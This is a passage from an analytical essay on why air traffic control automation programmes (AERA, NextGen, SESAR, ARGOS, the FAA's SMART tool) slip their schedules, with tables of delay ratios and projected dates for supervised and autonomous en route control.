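NASA then took up the idea as Erzberger's Advanced Airspace Concept. Early NASA charts showed automated airspace arriving between roughly 2015 and 2025. The simulations went fairly well, but the software did not enter service, and no single decision seems to have ended it. NASA does research and can't install systems in control centres, so the FAA would have had to buy the system while still replacing its own basic computers. Nobody had settled the rule for switching between the main program and its backup. The concept also needed nearly every aircraft to accept clearances by data link. McNally, Mueller and colleagues, in *A Near-Term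 Concept for Trajectory-Based Operations with Air/Ground Data Link Communication* (2010), could cite the use of such clearances over the oceans, where traffic is sparse and a slow reply matters less. US en route centres started using them only in the late 2010s.

### NextGen and SESAR

Congress started NextGen, the next American modernisation programme, in 2003 with 2025 as its target. Its early concept gave automation much of the work of keeping aircraft apart along agreed flight paths. Controllers received a new en route computer system, better position data and some text messaging, but they still make every tactical decision themselves. The computer system was in place at all 20 centres by March 2015, instead of the end of 2010. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA's Plan for ATC Modernization* (2026), Senator Tammy Duckworth called NextGen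 "incredibly disappointing". That seems a harsh judgement of the infrastructure but a fair one of automation for controllers.

Europe's SESAR programme originally aimed, among other goals, to triple capacity and halve the cost per flight by 2020, but it did neither. It has produced better conflict detection and data sharing, and much research on automation that controllers do not yet use. A 2009 EU rule required most airliners flying at high altitude to have data link by February 2015. After technical problems with the connections, the European Commission postponed the deadline to February 2020.

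### How far plans slip

The table measures several of these projects from the date of the plan or contract.

| Project | Planned wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workstations (1988 contract) | 5.5 years | About 10 years, for a simpler version | 1.9 |
| First AERA software (1985 plan) | 8 years | 21.5 years, for an advisory tool at every centre | 2.7 |
| US en route computers (2003) | 7.5 years | 12 years | 1.6 |
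| Data link on European airliners (2009 rule) | 6 years | 11 years | 1.8 |
| Final phases of AERA (1985 plan) | 15 years | Never arrived | None |

The projects that arrived took between 1.6 and 2.7 times as long as planned. These are a handful of cases, and the AERA ratio would fall to 1.3 if measured only to the Indianapolis trial. Still, they show a clear enough pattern: equipment that helps controllers arrives late and in a reduced form, and software that takes over from them in tactical control has not arrived.

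### The current plans

| Plan | Date | Design it implies for tactical control |
|---|---|---|
| FAA system replacement | Largely by the end of 2028 | Human-in-the-loop |
| European ATM Master Plan, 2025 edition | First set of deployments by 2035, full vision by 2045 | Human-in-the-loop at first, with software acting under supervision later |
| ARGOS at Maastricht | No firm date | Human-in-the-loop for complex traffic; the software acts alone in basic traffic |
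| EASA's first AI roadmap (2020) | First approvals around 2025, autonomous airliners from 2035 | Levels 1 to 3, but mainly for cockpits |
| NATS | No date | Human-in-the-loop |

The FAA's plan, which the government announced in May 2025, is mainly for new radars, communications and computers. Congress has provided $12.5 billion as a down payment, and the contractor Peraton is to manage the work. Duckworth supported giving the FAA at least $20 billion more, but complained that in seven months it had not produced a plan with concrete milestones. The project includes replacing the separate computer systems for en route and airport traffic with a single platform, which is close to what the Advanced Automation System attempted. If the schedule slips as earlier ones did, the work will finish between 2031 and 2035. Some parts should arrive sooner, because radars and cables are easier to deliver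 than software.

SESAR's 2045 date is more believable than the American dates of the 1980s simply because it is so far away, but that also makes it of little use for checking progress. The 2035 milestone will be a better test, although it consists mostly of tools and connections that leave the controller in charge.

ARGOS is the only one of these plans in which a working control centre intends software to separate airliners by itself. EUROCONTROL's summary gives no year for this. In June 2026 the project was still looking for a programmer to work on the controllers' displays. In its call for tenders, *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services*, EUROCONTROL asks for experience with safety standards at software assurance level 3, on a scale where 1 is the strictest. Software that sends clearances unaided would presumably need a stricter level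 than the display.

EASA's early dates have slipped too. Under its first roadmap, approvals should have been under way by November 2025, but that month EASA was only proposing its first specifications for levels 1 and 2. Its 2026 draft guidance gives service providers no date for level 3.

NATS makes the fewest promises. In June 2026 it hosted a European working group on automation at Swanwick, and in its account of the meeting it writes about "support tools" and building confidence through prototypes before deployment. This fits its commitment to keep humans in the loop for the foreseeable future.

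### What holds automation up, and what better AI would change

Limited software capability was never the largest cause of delay. If AERA's algorithms had been perfect and free in 1988, the Advanced Automation System would have cost 4% less and arrived about as late. Software capability did limit AERA's designers, but better AI will probably remove most of that limit within a few years.

Procurement did more damage. The FAA kept changing its requirements while IBM was writing code by hand, so each change added months of delay. If AI can rewrite and test a program in days, these changes would cause much less delay. Someone at the agency must still decide what the screen should look like, and assessors may have to repeat part of their work after each change.

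AI would shorten only part of the assurance process. It can search for failures and help prove that code meets its specification, but shadow trials and experiments with controllers would take as long as before.

Airlines would hardly equip aircraft any faster. Airliners fly for 20 years or more, and airlines fit new equipment when an aircraft is due for maintenance or when a regulator forces them to. The European data link deadline slipped five years, even though the technology was already in use elsewhere.

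Reaching agreement with controllers could become harder as AI improves. A tool that can run a sector threatens far more jobs than one that suggests headings, so a union has more reason to bargain hard over it.

Suppose a tactical system needs four years of software development, then four of assurance, then four of buying, equipping and negotiating. If AI cuts software development to six months and halves the assurance time, the total falls from 12 years to six and a half, and the old slippage ratios would be too pessimistic. But even if software and assurance took no time, the last four years would remain. If the stages overlap, AI saves less time, because the slowest stage determines the deployment date.

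### Why SMART was quick

SMART, the FAA's flow management tool, went from contract to national use in 20 weeks and started on time. *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo) reported the target month when Air Space Intelligence was only said to be close to winning the contract.

The tool faced few of the usual obstacles to deployment. The company had been selling similar software to an airline since 2021, so most of the development came before the contract and isn't counted in the 20 weeks. No aircraft needed new equipment. The tool sits outside the system that controllers use to separate traffic, so the FAA could add it without replacing anything and could switch it off. Most importantly, the tool gives recommendations rather than clearances, and a bad recommendation is much less dangerous.

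Some of the speed came from steps that the FAA skipped or has not shown it completed. It left out the controllers' union, and lawmakers were still asking for evidence of testing after the national expansion. A European provider could not lawfully introduce a conflict resolver that way. URET is a better comparison for an advisory tool on the controller's own screen. It took almost 11 years to spread from one centre to all 20.

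### Likely dates for each design

The ranges below are judgements for en route tactical control of airliners, based on the total time the remaining steps would take from the end of 2026. They depend on rapid progress in AI, continued funding, and no accident turning the public against automation.

| Design | First regular use | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop: software proposes clearances at a major centre | 2028–2033 | Existing rules are enough; 1 to 4 years for evidence and approval, 1 to 3 for training and introduction |
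| Human-on-the-loop, quiet traffic at one centre | 2031–2040 | 2 to 4 years for rules, 2 to 6 for evidence and approval, 1 to 4 for staffing agreements and introduction |
| Human-on-the-loop, busy traffic | 2039–2060 | 5 to 10 years of good results in quiet traffic, then 3 to 10 for a new safety case and introduction; data link on nearly every aircraft |
| Full autonomy, quiet traffic | 2041 at the earliest | At least 5 years of supervised operation, then at least 5 for level 3 rules, evidence and introduction |
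| Full autonomy, busy traffic | No useful estimate | A backup that can handle all the traffic without controllers |

The range for proposed clearances covers only the first centre to use them. National use in a large country could easily take another five to ten years, even if the tool spreads faster than URET did.

The earliest date for ARGOS could move from 2031 to 2029 if the authorities accept its hand-written rules as conventional software, because it would not have to wait for the AI regulations. Maastricht would prefer to skip the stage in which a controller watches the software and make its night operation fully autonomous from the start. The table is based on the assumption that the authorities will want a controller available to override the software, at least in the first years.

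There is no upper limit on the date for full autonomy because nobody has said what evidence would be enough. The date depends more on when a regulator publishes a standard that a provider can meet than on when the software becomes good. If EASA published one for quiet traffic in the next few years, 2041 would start to look too late. Demand for removing the controller may also be weak. Airlines would get most of the route shortening from software with a controller still watching, as they would have with AERA, so the provider would take on the extra risk mainly to save the wages of a small night shift.
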